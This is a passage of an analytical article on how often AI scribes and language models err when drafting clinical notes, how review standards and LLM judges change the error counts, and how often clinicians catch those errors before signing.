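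The headline percentages hide this because they have different denominators. The 3.45% is a share of everything said in the room, including greetings and "okay". Per note, the doctors found about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, a ninefold difference. (One fact can take up several spoken sentences, so the number of missing facts may be lower.)

Major unsupported sentences were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These appear to be percentages of all 191 unsupported sentences, since as percentages of the 84 major ones they would add up to little more than a third. If so, about 40 of the 84 were in the plan, which colleagues read to find out what to do next. Sentences denying something said in the consultation were also mostly in the plan. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the problem that had brought the patient in,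 35% concerned past illness, medicines, family or social history, and only 10% concerned the explanation and plan, so a doctor who checks only the plan will miss most of them.

### What changing the prompt did

Because the team counted errors after each change, it could see which changes helped. The table shows five of the experiments, with 25 notes in each.

| Experiment | Unsupported sentences (major) | Omissions (major) |
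|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 8: the same, with revised template and style rules | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| 5: model lists the facts before writing | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 6: model fills in fixed fields | 4 (not given) | 191 (61) |
| 11: the same, with style rules and set headings | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

Between experiments 3 and 8, the team removed a warning from the prompt that every decision was "life or death" and told the model to be highly detailed, to record every important negative finding, and to give each medicine's dose and frequency. Omissions fell by more than a third, as one would expect after a request for more detail. Both prompts forbade the model to add anything not in the transcript.

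The paper also reports a 75% fall in major hallucinations between these two experiments, from four to one. But if five errors were split between the experiments at random, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Minor hallucinations rose from five to seven, so the total only fell from nine to eight.

When the model was asked to list the facts first, unsupported sentences rose sixfold and omissions also increased. This may be because a list loses the context of a fact, such as whether the patient has a symptom now or had it last year. The reviewers' labels showed the problem before the method was used in patient care.

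The best results probably overstate the improvement slightly, because the team adjusted its prompts after seeing the errors in a set of consultations, then tested them on the same set. Some of the new rules may work less well on other consultations.

Asgari and colleagues also report that their best experiments beat the estimated human rate of one error and four omissions per note, but this compares the model's major errors with all the errors in human notes. With minor errors included, experiment 8 had about 0.3 unsupported sentences and 3.4 omissions per note, which is still lower than the human rate but much closer to it. The notes that the team's own clinicians wrote from transcripts for experiment 17 are a better baseline, because the same rules applied to them. They had slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4's notes but fewer omissions, so neither set was clearly better.

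### From sentences to notes

A clinician signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error matters more in practice than the share of sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, whatever the other sentences contain, then the chance that a note of 30 sentences has at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 = 1 − 0.9853^30 ≈ 0.36

So a rate of about one sentence in 70 becomes more than one note in three.

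Errors often come in groups, but the formula treats them as independent. If the model records the wrong knee in the history, it may repeat the mistake in the assessment and the plan. A confused conversation or a bad prompt can also produce several errors in one note. When errors are grouped, the same number of them affects fewer notes. The 191 unsupported sentences would affect 42% of the 450 notes if each were in a different note, but only 21% if each affected note had two.

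Errors clustered in experiment 5, whose 25 notes contained 54 of the 191. For notes of the study's average length, the independence formula predicts that about 35% would contain at least one error. Treating experiment 5 separately, and assuming that errors fell at random within each group, lowers this to about 31%. Clustering within individual notes would lower it further. The 84 sentences with major errors can have affected at most 84 notes (19%).

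Published hallucination rates may therefore vary so widely partly because studies count errors in different units. The lowest rate in the range that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives, 1.47%, comes from Asgari and colleagues. If the same errors were counted by note, the rate could be as high as 42%.

### A hundred emergency visits in San Francisco

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, did count errors by document. It used a random sample of 100 visits by adults who went home from the emergency department. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 each turned the emergency clinician's note, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary. Because the source was a written note, the models didn't have to pick out what mattered from a half-hour conversation.

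Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note, checking ten parts of the visit for inaccuracies (wrong statements), fabrications and omissions. They agreed on over 90% of judgments (before any correction for chance) and settled the rest between themselves or took them to a senior emergency physician.

| Kind of error | GPT-3.5 summaries affected | GPT-4 summaries affected | Errors in GPT-4 summaries | Mean potential harm (0–7) |
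|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% | 10 | 0.70 |
| Fabrication | 64% | 42% | 48 | 0.42 |
| Omission | 50% | 47% | 64 | 0.67 |

Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's had no error of any kind.

These errors showed little sign of clustering. If 48 fabrications were spread at random over 100 summaries, about 38 summaries would contain at least one, and the residents found fabrications in 42. For the 64 omissions, the expected number is about 47, and the residents found omissions in 47. But the residents recorded whether each part of a summary contained an error, so several mistakes in one part may have counted as one, which would hide some clustering.

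GPT-4's errors occurred in much the same places as in the mock consultations. Four of the ten inaccuracies were in the plan, and most fabrications were in the plan or among other events of the visit. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%). The model left out a heart murmur, a cut on a patient's left side and a report of a suspicious injury. It also reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement examination that helps doctors recognise a stroke in dizzy patients.

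Many of the fabrications would not have happened in a hospital. The notes had gaps where software had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled 15 of them with guesses, such as "headache". It also added follow-up appointments and advice on when to come back. Williams and colleagues had instructed it to add nothing, but they had also requested a discharge summary, which usually contains such instructions. They point out that the advice was often suitable for the patient. When they excluded these two groups of errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

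Setting aside the gaps is fair, but the follow-up errors vary in how much harm they can do. A standard warning to return with a fever does little damage even if nobody gave it, whereas an invented appointment can do more. One summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was nowhere in the note. A family doctor who read it might assume that someone had already made the referrals and so not make them. Whether to count such sentences depends on the review standard.

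Both teams used June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which is now very old, so neither the 1.47% nor the 42% is a reliable guide to current models.

### Harm that a reviewer imagines

Few researchers grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. In San Francisco, after the main analysis, a senior emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's summaries for potential harm. Williams and colleagues adapted the scale from one that a US government agency had designed to record actual harm, rewording it to cover harm that might happen. It runs from 0 for no harm to 7 for death, with 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm.

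The mean harm score was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. The highest, at 6, was a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient who had a migraine. GPT-4 had written it to fill a gap left by the removal of identifying details, so it belongs to a group of errors that the team had good reason to set aside. The other two errors, both scored 4, were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other left out a patient's eye pressure measurement.

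A mean is a poor summary of scores like these. Eleven harmless errors and one potentially fatal error have a mean score of 0.58, almost the same as the study's result. The mean is also calculated per error rather than per patient, so adding a dozen trivial mistakes to every summary would lower it.

The scores depend on what the reviewer imagines will happen next. Suppose the pressure in a patient's eye was high. The patient could lose sight if the next doctor relies on the summary and never finds out, but would come to no harm if that doctor measures the pressure again, as many would. A reviewer who gives a score of 4 is assuming something like the first outcome. Another summary failed to mention a concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol), which can destroy the liver, and this omission must have scored 3 or less. The reviewing physician may have known from the full note that the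 danger had passed, or may have expected someone else to catch it. Because only one person did the scoring, there is no way to tell how much a colleague's scores would have differed.

The grid that Asgari and colleagues used separates severity from likelihood, which is an improvement, but its likelihood is the chance that an error appears in a note. Nobody in either study estimated the chance that an error in a note leads to an injury, so the scores can't predict how many patients would be harmed. They are better suited to deciding which errors to fix first, or to comparing two sets of documents scored by the same people.

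Reviewers who compared machine-written documents with physicians' own have favoured the physicians. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), another San Francisco study, reviewers scored summaries of 100 hospital stays for overall potential harm from 0 to 7. The model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and the physicians' 4.50. These scores also depend on consequences that reviewers imagined, but they imagined them for both human and machine text.

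Harm is difficult to observe directly because serious injuries from paperwork are rare and hard to trace. If a hospital used drafts for 300 discharges and saw no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Researchers also can't ethically send patients home with uncorrected drafts to see whether they are harmed.

Stanford researchers tested a tool in live care. According to the medical reference service epocrates, for ten weeks the tool emailed draft discharge summaries overnight to the doctors on one hospital unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the drafts as safe, with rare errors. These doctors knew the patients, so they could judge the consequences of an error better than a reviewer with only a transcript. But the safety results came from the doctors' own reports, which could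 not include errors they didn't notice.

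## An audit of three AI scribes and the standard used to count their errors

The Asgari and Williams studies each had doctors mark errors under a single review standard, so neither shows how much its counts depended on that standard. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the errors in notes from three commercial AI scribes. They then had a model judge a sample of the suspected errors again, under a looser standard for what counted as an error. The share of sampled notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

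The team did this work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems. Composo used none of its commercial products in the audit and, unlike Tortus and Suki, has no scribe to sell. It still has an interest in the conclusion, because buyers who learn that error rates depend on how errors are counted may want help with counting.

### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

The team ran 142 consultations through three products, which it calls Scribes A, B and C. Of these, 57 were British mock consultations from the collection that Asgari's team also used, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them it planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C received recordings. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes for each consultation, one in each of two templates. Scribes A and B have no notes for one consultation,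 which leaves 565 notes. None of the products received a patient record.

Most of the notes date from August 2026 and the rest from June, so the complaint made about Ontario's test, that it used old software, applies much less to this audit.

Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript 12 times, looking for one known type of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review, and nobody has looked at the other 7,780.

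Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then judged each of the 5,898 alleged errors separately, given the full note and transcript and told to reject any allegation they could defensibly reject. The two models agreed in rejecting 4,663 and upholding 423. They disagreed on the other 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, bringing the total upheld to 618.

Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings contain many duplicates. A model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes with at least one upheld error, which was 177 of 565, or 31.3%.

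That figure depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43% of the notes from the British mock consultations, 28% of those from the American visits, and 17% of those from the team's own scripts, so the planted traps did not inflate the total. The rates for the three products were 21%, 40% and 42%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because Scribe A had an easier input. No clinicians wrote notes from the same consultations, so the audit can't show whether they would have done better.

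A scribe connected to a hospital's records would usually know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and calendar dates, 24.8% of notes still contained an error. The rate for a connected scribe could be higher or lower, because access to the record might also prevent other mistakes, such as a wrong drug on the medication list, and might cause new ones when the record conflicts with what the patient says.

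### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group, with 111 findings (about 47 distinct errors), concerned allergies and medicines. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose but still looks like a normal prescription. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Doctors use both for itchy skin, so the wrong one would not look out of place. Scribe C also replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. A reader who saw nifedipine in a medication list would probably assume the patient had high blood pressure.

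In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin, an early treatment for a suspected heart attack. Few doctors would risk ignoring such an entry, so the patient might go without the drug.

The scribes also made up names and sexes (93 findings). A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Clinical notes usually open with the patient's age and sex, so a reader expects these details and has no reason to wonder where they came from. Scribe C made a more obvious error when it called a patient Gemzar, which is a brand of chemotherapy.

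Scribe A often left out the diagnosis (53 findings). For example, a doctor tells a patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note includes the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The advice makes sense for a stomach upset, so a reader can infer the diagnosis without noticing that it is missing. Both of Scribe A's templates had the problem and neither of the other products did, which suggests a fault in how Scribe A lays out its notes.

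When patients gave a relative date, Scribes B and C sometimes converted it to a calendar date (44 findings). One patient said the pain "started yesterday", and the note dated it to August 9, 2026, because the software counted back from the day the team played the recording. In a clinic, this calculation would often be right. The exact date looks like the result of careful history-taking, even though the patient never gave one.

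Both of these products also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls (42 findings, from ten consultations). In one call, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet Scribe C's note has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. The description may be accurate, since the patient supplied it, but the next doctor will believe that a colleague saw the rash. Examination sections are so common that a reader would be more likely to notice if one were missing. In a related error that was easier to spot, Scribe C listed a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the measurements from the visit and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C, an implausible body temperature.

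Another 32 findings concerned planned tests that a note recorded as done. One patient still had to arrange with reception for an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. In a similar case, a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. The notes named the right test and drugs, and changed only the tense or the word "or". A colleague who thinks the ECG was done may look for the result, or may assume it was normal and not order one.

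One unusual error involves a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The doctor proposes one, then immediately changes their mind and says they will brace the arm instead. Scribe A's note reads "Thumb spica applied". Every word has a basis in the transcript, so a reviewer who searched for the splint and stopped at the first mention would approve the sentence. Fox and colleagues could not place the error in any published scheme, because the scribe neither invented the splint nor reversed a statement about it. Two products made the mistake, but only in this one consultation, which is too little to tell how common it is.

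### The same accusations under a looser standard

For the experiment on the review standard, the team drew 115 notes with 1,295 suspected errors. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these suspected errors under the strict instruction. It judged them again under a lenient instruction, with the same notes, transcripts and settings.

The strict instruction was to reject an accusation of error when uncertain or if the note was at all defensible. Paraphrases, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inferences and clinically unimportant differences did not count as errors. This instruction favoured the scribe, because it was strict with the accuser. The lenient instruction was to uphold an accusation if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

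| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction changed 902 of Claude's verdicts, all from rejected to upheld. The lenient review also upheld all 134 errors that the three models had upheld together. Both standards therefore count the clearest errors, and the lenient one also counts less clear ones.

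The choice of model also affected the error count. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude did. If the team had relied on GPT-5.5 alone, it might have reported errors in half of the notes.

Claude's search was meant to be over-inclusive and produced about 11 alleged errors per note, so a reviewer who accepts four-fifths of them will find at least one error in almost any note. The 97% therefore does not mean that nearly every note was dangerous.

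The two instructions also differ in whether trivial errors count, whether poor documentation habits count, and who gets the benefit of the doubt. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these differences, but the results for different kinds of error offer a clue. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld went from 4.3% with the three models under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one. Such text is usually true, so it can nearly always be defended, yet most people would move it if asked.

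Even under the strict instruction, the models in the full audit upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and other values, and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. They upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions and 4.5% of cases where a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, such as the ECG that nobody had performed. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict count therefore favours errors that are easy to prove, which are not always the ones that matter most.

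### A doubtful "yes"

Two sensible standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same note. In one exchange, a clinician speculated about which medicines a patient was taking, and the patient answered with an ambiguous "yes". Two of the scribes recorded this as a confirmed list of current medicines. Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected the claim that these notes were wrong, but a clinician who later reviewed the two cases judged both to be errors of the most serious grade.

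The notes are acceptable if the rule is that a note may contain whatever a competent doctor would reasonably conclude from the conversation. The patient heard a suggestion and said yes, and doctors routinely compile medication lists from such exchanges. If they left off every drug that a patient had not confirmed beyond doubt, the lists would omit medicines that people take, and a colleague might prescribe something that interacts with one of them.

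If the rule is that a note must not express more certainty than the conversation did, both notes are wrong. The next prescriber will check a new drug against the list without knowing that an entry began as a guess. One added word, "unconfirmed", would have warned them.

Each rule protects patients from a different mistake. A pharmacy record might show which medicines the patient had collected, but it would not show what the scribes should have written based on that "yes".

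### Two clinicians who almost always agreed

Two clinicians checked samples of the models' verdicts. The first, a physician and an author of the paper, had designed the method. This physician read an unlabelled mix of 21 upheld errors and nine rejected ones, and judged 20 of the 21 genuine. The exception concerned when and why a patient had stopped a medicine, where the transcript was uncertain. The second clinician, Hannah Warren-Miell, had no other part in the study. She read 12 different upheld errors and judged them all genuine.

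They also judged all 13 rejected accusations in these samples to be real errors, nine in the physician's sample and four in Warren-Miell's. Those 13 came from a group of 1,697 that the models had rated as highly important but rejected. If three-quarters of that group are real errors, the total would be about three times the 618 the team reported. On this reading, the clinicians' standard is much closer to the lenient instruction, and 31.3% is too low.

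But the two clinicians answered "genuine" 45 times out of 46, and people who tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags would produce the same result. Each item came with a description of the alleged error and supporting quotations. Warren-Miell took a median of two minutes per item, but her fastest took 24 seconds. That is not long enough to read a consultation, so she probably relied on the quotations for some items. The samples contained no deliberately false accusations, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored 21 out of 21 and 12 out of 12.

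There is some evidence that clinicians don't simply agree. In a separate test, the same physician reviewed ten suspected omissions that the models had rejected, judged eight to be fair rejections, and could not judge the other two. These were mostly less serious cases, and most items showed only part of the note. The physician was also asked what the study should have counted, rather than whether the note contained a genuine failure, and this change of wording may have affected the physician as it affected Claude.

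Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Henry Bergman and others, in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were real. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale interpreted like kappa. They would have agreed completely if all ten had accepted every flag.

Adding some flags known to be wrong to the samples would show how readily these two clinicians accept a flag, and having both read the same items would show whether they share a standard. Outsiders can repeat only part of the check because the team withheld the notes because of the scribes' terms of service. The published findings include the evidence from the transcripts, but not the full notes it is supposed to contradict.

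### Why earlier audits found mostly omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the upheld errors in Fox's audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Much of the difference comes from how the reviewers looked for errors.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 14 simulated visits and a one-line request. Two clinical experts had listed the facts each note should contain, and raters checked the notes against these lists. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) later used checklists from the same project to grade five scribes on 14 simulated visits. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), trainee doctors read the doctor's part from scripts of 11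 real visits while a scribe listened, then looked for errors in its draft.

| Audit | Source of the notes | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Checklist of expected facts | 86% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Checklist of expected facts | 76% |
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes | Trainee doctors read the drafts | 83% and 54% |
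| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes | Models searched, then tried to reject each finding | 23% |

A checklist works very well for finding omissions, because a rater checks the note for each fact on the list. It doesn't help in the same way with finding invented facts. It can also give trivial and serious omissions the same weight. Kernberg's examples of omissions include a patient's lack of appetite and a recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital. A model given Fox's strict instruction might well classify the first omission as unimportant, but would be very unlikely to classify the second that way.

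The search by Fox's team produced 1,284 suspected omissions, but the team reported few because the models rejected nearly all of them. If the models had upheld suspected omissions as often as suspected fabrications, omissions would have made up about 44% of the total. That is still below the lowest earlier figure, so the strict instruction probably explains much of the gap but not all of it. The search may also have missed some omissions, since models are poor at detecting what is missing from a note, as the team reports in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

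A less obvious rule, which treats a fact as recorded if it appears anywhere in the note, also lowered the count. When a model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, it found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Suppose a penicillin allergy is missing from the allergy list but the plan mentions it as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. Under Fox's rule, the allergy counts as recorded. A reviewer thinking of the next prescriber, who will look only at the list, would call it an omission.

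Some of the variation comes from the products. The two scribes in Biro's study made almost the same number of errors per note, 3.0 and 2.8, and the same two reviewers classified the errors of both. But omissions were 83% of the errors for one scribe and 54% for the other, which had far more irrelevant or misplaced text.

An overall rating can hide omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions or deleted words with each, but still rated all their notes "good" or "excellent".

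### When physicians review their own drafts

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to review drafts of notes from their own visits during a trial in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteers used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real details from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

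When omissions are counted the same way, 15.4% of the notes in Fox's audit had one, close to Taylor's 18%. About 32% of Taylor's notes had an error that the physician rated above negligible, almost the same as Fox's 31.3%. The two studies used very different methods to get these figures, so the similar results don't necessarily confirm each other.

Taylor's physicians had to say whether the draft left out anything they would have included. That definition of an omission is much closer to Fox's lenient instruction, under which almost every note was found faulty, than to the strict one. The physicians probably reported fewer errors because they had to find them from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without a list of 11 alleged errors per note to check. A lenient standard applied to the few errors that a busy reader notices can give the same total as a strict standard applied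 to a long list.

The same ratings can support very different error rates. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 of their draft notes from 1 to 5. The study counts a 4 or a 5 as favourable, and 87% of the notes received one of these ratings. But only 40% received a 5, and a doctor who gives a 4 may have seen something wrong. The share of notes that fell short is 13% if a 4 counts as accurate and 60% if it doesn't.

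### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Under Fox's strict instruction, a "justified clinical inference" doesn't count as an error, and some researchers think every audit should make this exception. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a model check notes from 100 consultations under two rules. It marked 35.2% of the notes' statements as hallucinations when it flagged everything that nobody had explicitly said, and 9.1% when it accepted medically reasonable inferences. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The team works for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from a lower rate.

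Augnito's literal rule is strict with the scribe and produces the high figure, whereas Fox's strict instruction produces the low one.

Some of what the literal rule caught was plainly not wrong. One patient said he took Zestril, the note listed lisinopril, and the model called this a hallucination, although Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril. No sensible reviewer would agree, so part of the fall from 35.2% only corrects an unreasonable starting point. (The model also had a medical reference collection to consult under the second rule, so the instruction was not the only change.)

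The same patient has burning pain in his upper stomach after meals and at night, and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, often without food. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but the note gives it as a diagnosis. Vachhani and colleagues argue that a good note should include this kind of inference, and that penalising it would push developers towards notes that repeat the conversation without interpreting it.

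The argument is persuasive about how doctors write, but a doctor who wrote "peptic ulcer disease" would be recording their own conclusion. When software writes it, it is nobody's conclusion until the doctor agrees, and this doctor was still waiting for the test. "Suspected peptic ulcer" would have included the inference while showing that it was unconfirmed.

The inference rule is harder to justify for statements about what the doctor decided or did. The note also suggests referral to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persist. The doctor had not mentioned a referral, but the rule accepts the statement because guidelines recommend one. The advice is sound, but a later reader will take it for this doctor's plan. Ontario's reviewers treated a referral that nobody had mentioned as a fabrication. Reviewers who accept such a statement because it is good practice are judging whether the note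 is plausible and reporting the result as accuracy.

In another line, the man has a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means a pack a day for one year, and he had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. A pack a day is a fair guess, but if he smoked two, the true figure is 30. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer.

The inference rule's 9.1% is close to the annotators' 10.4%, which the team takes as support for the rule. But similar rates don't show that the model and the annotators flagged the same statements.

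According to The Next Web, 27 AI scribes are in use and regulators treat none of them as a medical device. NHS England requires an organisation that adopts one to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but, as Fox and colleagues point out, sets no standard for calculating it. A supplier with Augnito's results could therefore report either 35% or 9% for the same notes.

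## Whether clinicians catch the errors in drafts they sign

An error in a draft normally enters the patient's record only if the clinician who signs the note leaves it in. Defenders of the scribes in Ontario answered the auditor by saying that doctors review every note. To test that defence, researchers need to know which errors a draft contained and which remained after the doctor's review, and few have collected both.

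### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial that did collect both. Researchers at a paediatric emergency department assigned 153 children who were going home to receive either a conventional discharge document or one drafted by AI. Staff assembled the conventional documents from standard templates. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers wrote the AI drafts, which a clinician reviewed and signed. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

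The trial mainly tested whether families understood what had happened. At follow-up, the researchers measured how well each family's account matched the record, and the two groups differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The trial therefore detected no effect of the drafts, but an effect of about 0.1 in either direction remains possible, on a measure that seems to run from 0 to 1. The researchers presumably couldn't reach the families of the 36 children missing from the follow-up data.

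Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 (82%) of the 22 statements that the model had added without support. The model had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six (27%) of these.

The drafts contained 22 wrong expansions and 22 unsupported additions. After the clinicians' review, 16 wrong expansions and four unsupported additions remained, which cut the total from 44 to 20. A GP who has heard that AI invents facts, and checks the signed document for them, will be looking for the less common of the two errors.

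The gap between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors were independent, the true rate would lie between about 61% and 93% for additions and between 13% and 48% for expansions. The errors may not be independent, because a model that misreads an abbreviation once will probably misread it again in the next draft, and one doctor may have signed several of the documents. Even so, only a lot of repetition would explain a gap this large.

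These figures come only from the group with AI drafts, so randomisation doesn't strengthen them. It does help when comparing the two groups' final records. None of the 117 records contained a discrepancy rated seriously consequential, but finding none in the 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 20. The trial was also limited to a single hospital and did not follow the children's long-term health.

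The headline of Yesil's report fits the results for the abbreviations but is less fair to the clinicians on the additions, where they caught four out of five.

### Why a wrong expansion is hard to see

Suppose a doctor writes "d/c amoxicillin" in the chart of a child who has developed a rash, meaning "discontinue amoxicillin". But "d/c" can also stand for "discharge", and the draft reads "Discharged on amoxicillin". The draft also says "The child's brother has asthma", which nobody mentioned.

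The second sentence stands out because the doctor does not remember a brother. The first is easier to miss because it is about the right drug and appears where the doctor expects it. The doctor also remembers writing something about amoxicillin and knows what it meant. People who know what a text should say tend to read it that way, which is why they are poor proofreaders of their own work.

Checking the chart is also less likely to expose a wrongly expanded abbreviation than an invented detail. A doctor who looks for the brother finds nothing and deletes him, but one who checks the amoxicillin finds "d/c amoxicillin", which seems to confirm the draft. If a colleague wrote the abbreviation, the doctor who signs may never have known what it meant and has little reason to doubt the model's version.

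This explanation is plausible, but the trial's counts can't confirm it. Yesil writes that doctors "skim past" false expansions, though some may have noticed an odd expansion and left it because it was harmless. The absence of errors with serious consequences is consistent with that. An experiment could settle this by putting both kinds of error in the same drafts, matching them for potential harm, and asking the doctors afterwards what they had noticed.

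Omissions are probably even harder to catch. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that the reader has to recognise what is absent, whereas other errors are visible on the page. It also has some of the strongest evidence for human checking. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This improvement may not carry over to language models. Speech recognition confuses words that sound alike, often producing a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's errors usually appear in well-written sentences.

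### Errors planted in replies to patients

Nobody knows for certain how many errors an ordinary draft contains, so Biro and colleagues planted errors themselves in a 2025 experiment. They gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which were flawed. Each flawed draft was sent unedited by seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%).

The share of physicians who let an error through must be at least that high. It may be higher, because a physician can edit a draft, for example by adding a friendlier greeting, without correcting the wrong advice.

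The experiment was a simulation, so its percentages don't give a failure rate for real clinics. No patient was waiting for the answers, and physicians with nothing at stake may read less carefully. They also didn't know the patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that the woman asking about antibiotics is allergic to penicillin. But people who know that researchers are studying them may take more care than usual. More than one draft in five was flawed, so a physician who caught an early error had good reason to suspect the rest. A tool in daily use would probably produce flawed drafts less often, giving physicians less reason for suspicion.

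Evidence from AI replies in actual use resembles the result of the children's trial. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes software that checks such replies for errors. The software found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians had used, compared with 0.69, so clinicians were choosing the better drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient to seek urgent care, not explaining which symptoms should prompt a return, or not considering another diagnosis. These are all omissions, and a reply can answer the patient's question well without the missing advice.

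### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Automation bias, or complacency about a system that is usually right, can lead a doctor to accept an error in a draft, such as a dose that contradicts the chart on the next screen. It can also lead a doctor to miss an omission. If a draft leaves out an allergy, the doctor may not think to add it, even though they would have included it if they had written the note themselves.

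Doctors who don't compare every sentence of a draft with the record are not necessarily lazy, since doing so would use up much of the time the draft is meant to save. They have to decide how closely to read, and they base that decision on experience. A doctor who signs ten drafts a day and finds an error in one out of five will find two a day. If a new version of the software makes an error in only one draft out of 100, the same doctor can go two working weeks without finding any, and careful checking will start to feel like wasted effort.

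Better software can therefore produce a worse record, at least for a while. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch 80% of them, so that 4% of signed notes are wrong. The vendor halves the error rate to 10%, doctors relax and catch only half, and 5% of signed notes are now wrong. (These figures are invented. The effect also has a limit, since with errors in only 2% of drafts, doctors who caught nothing at all would still sign fewer wrong notes than they did at the start.)

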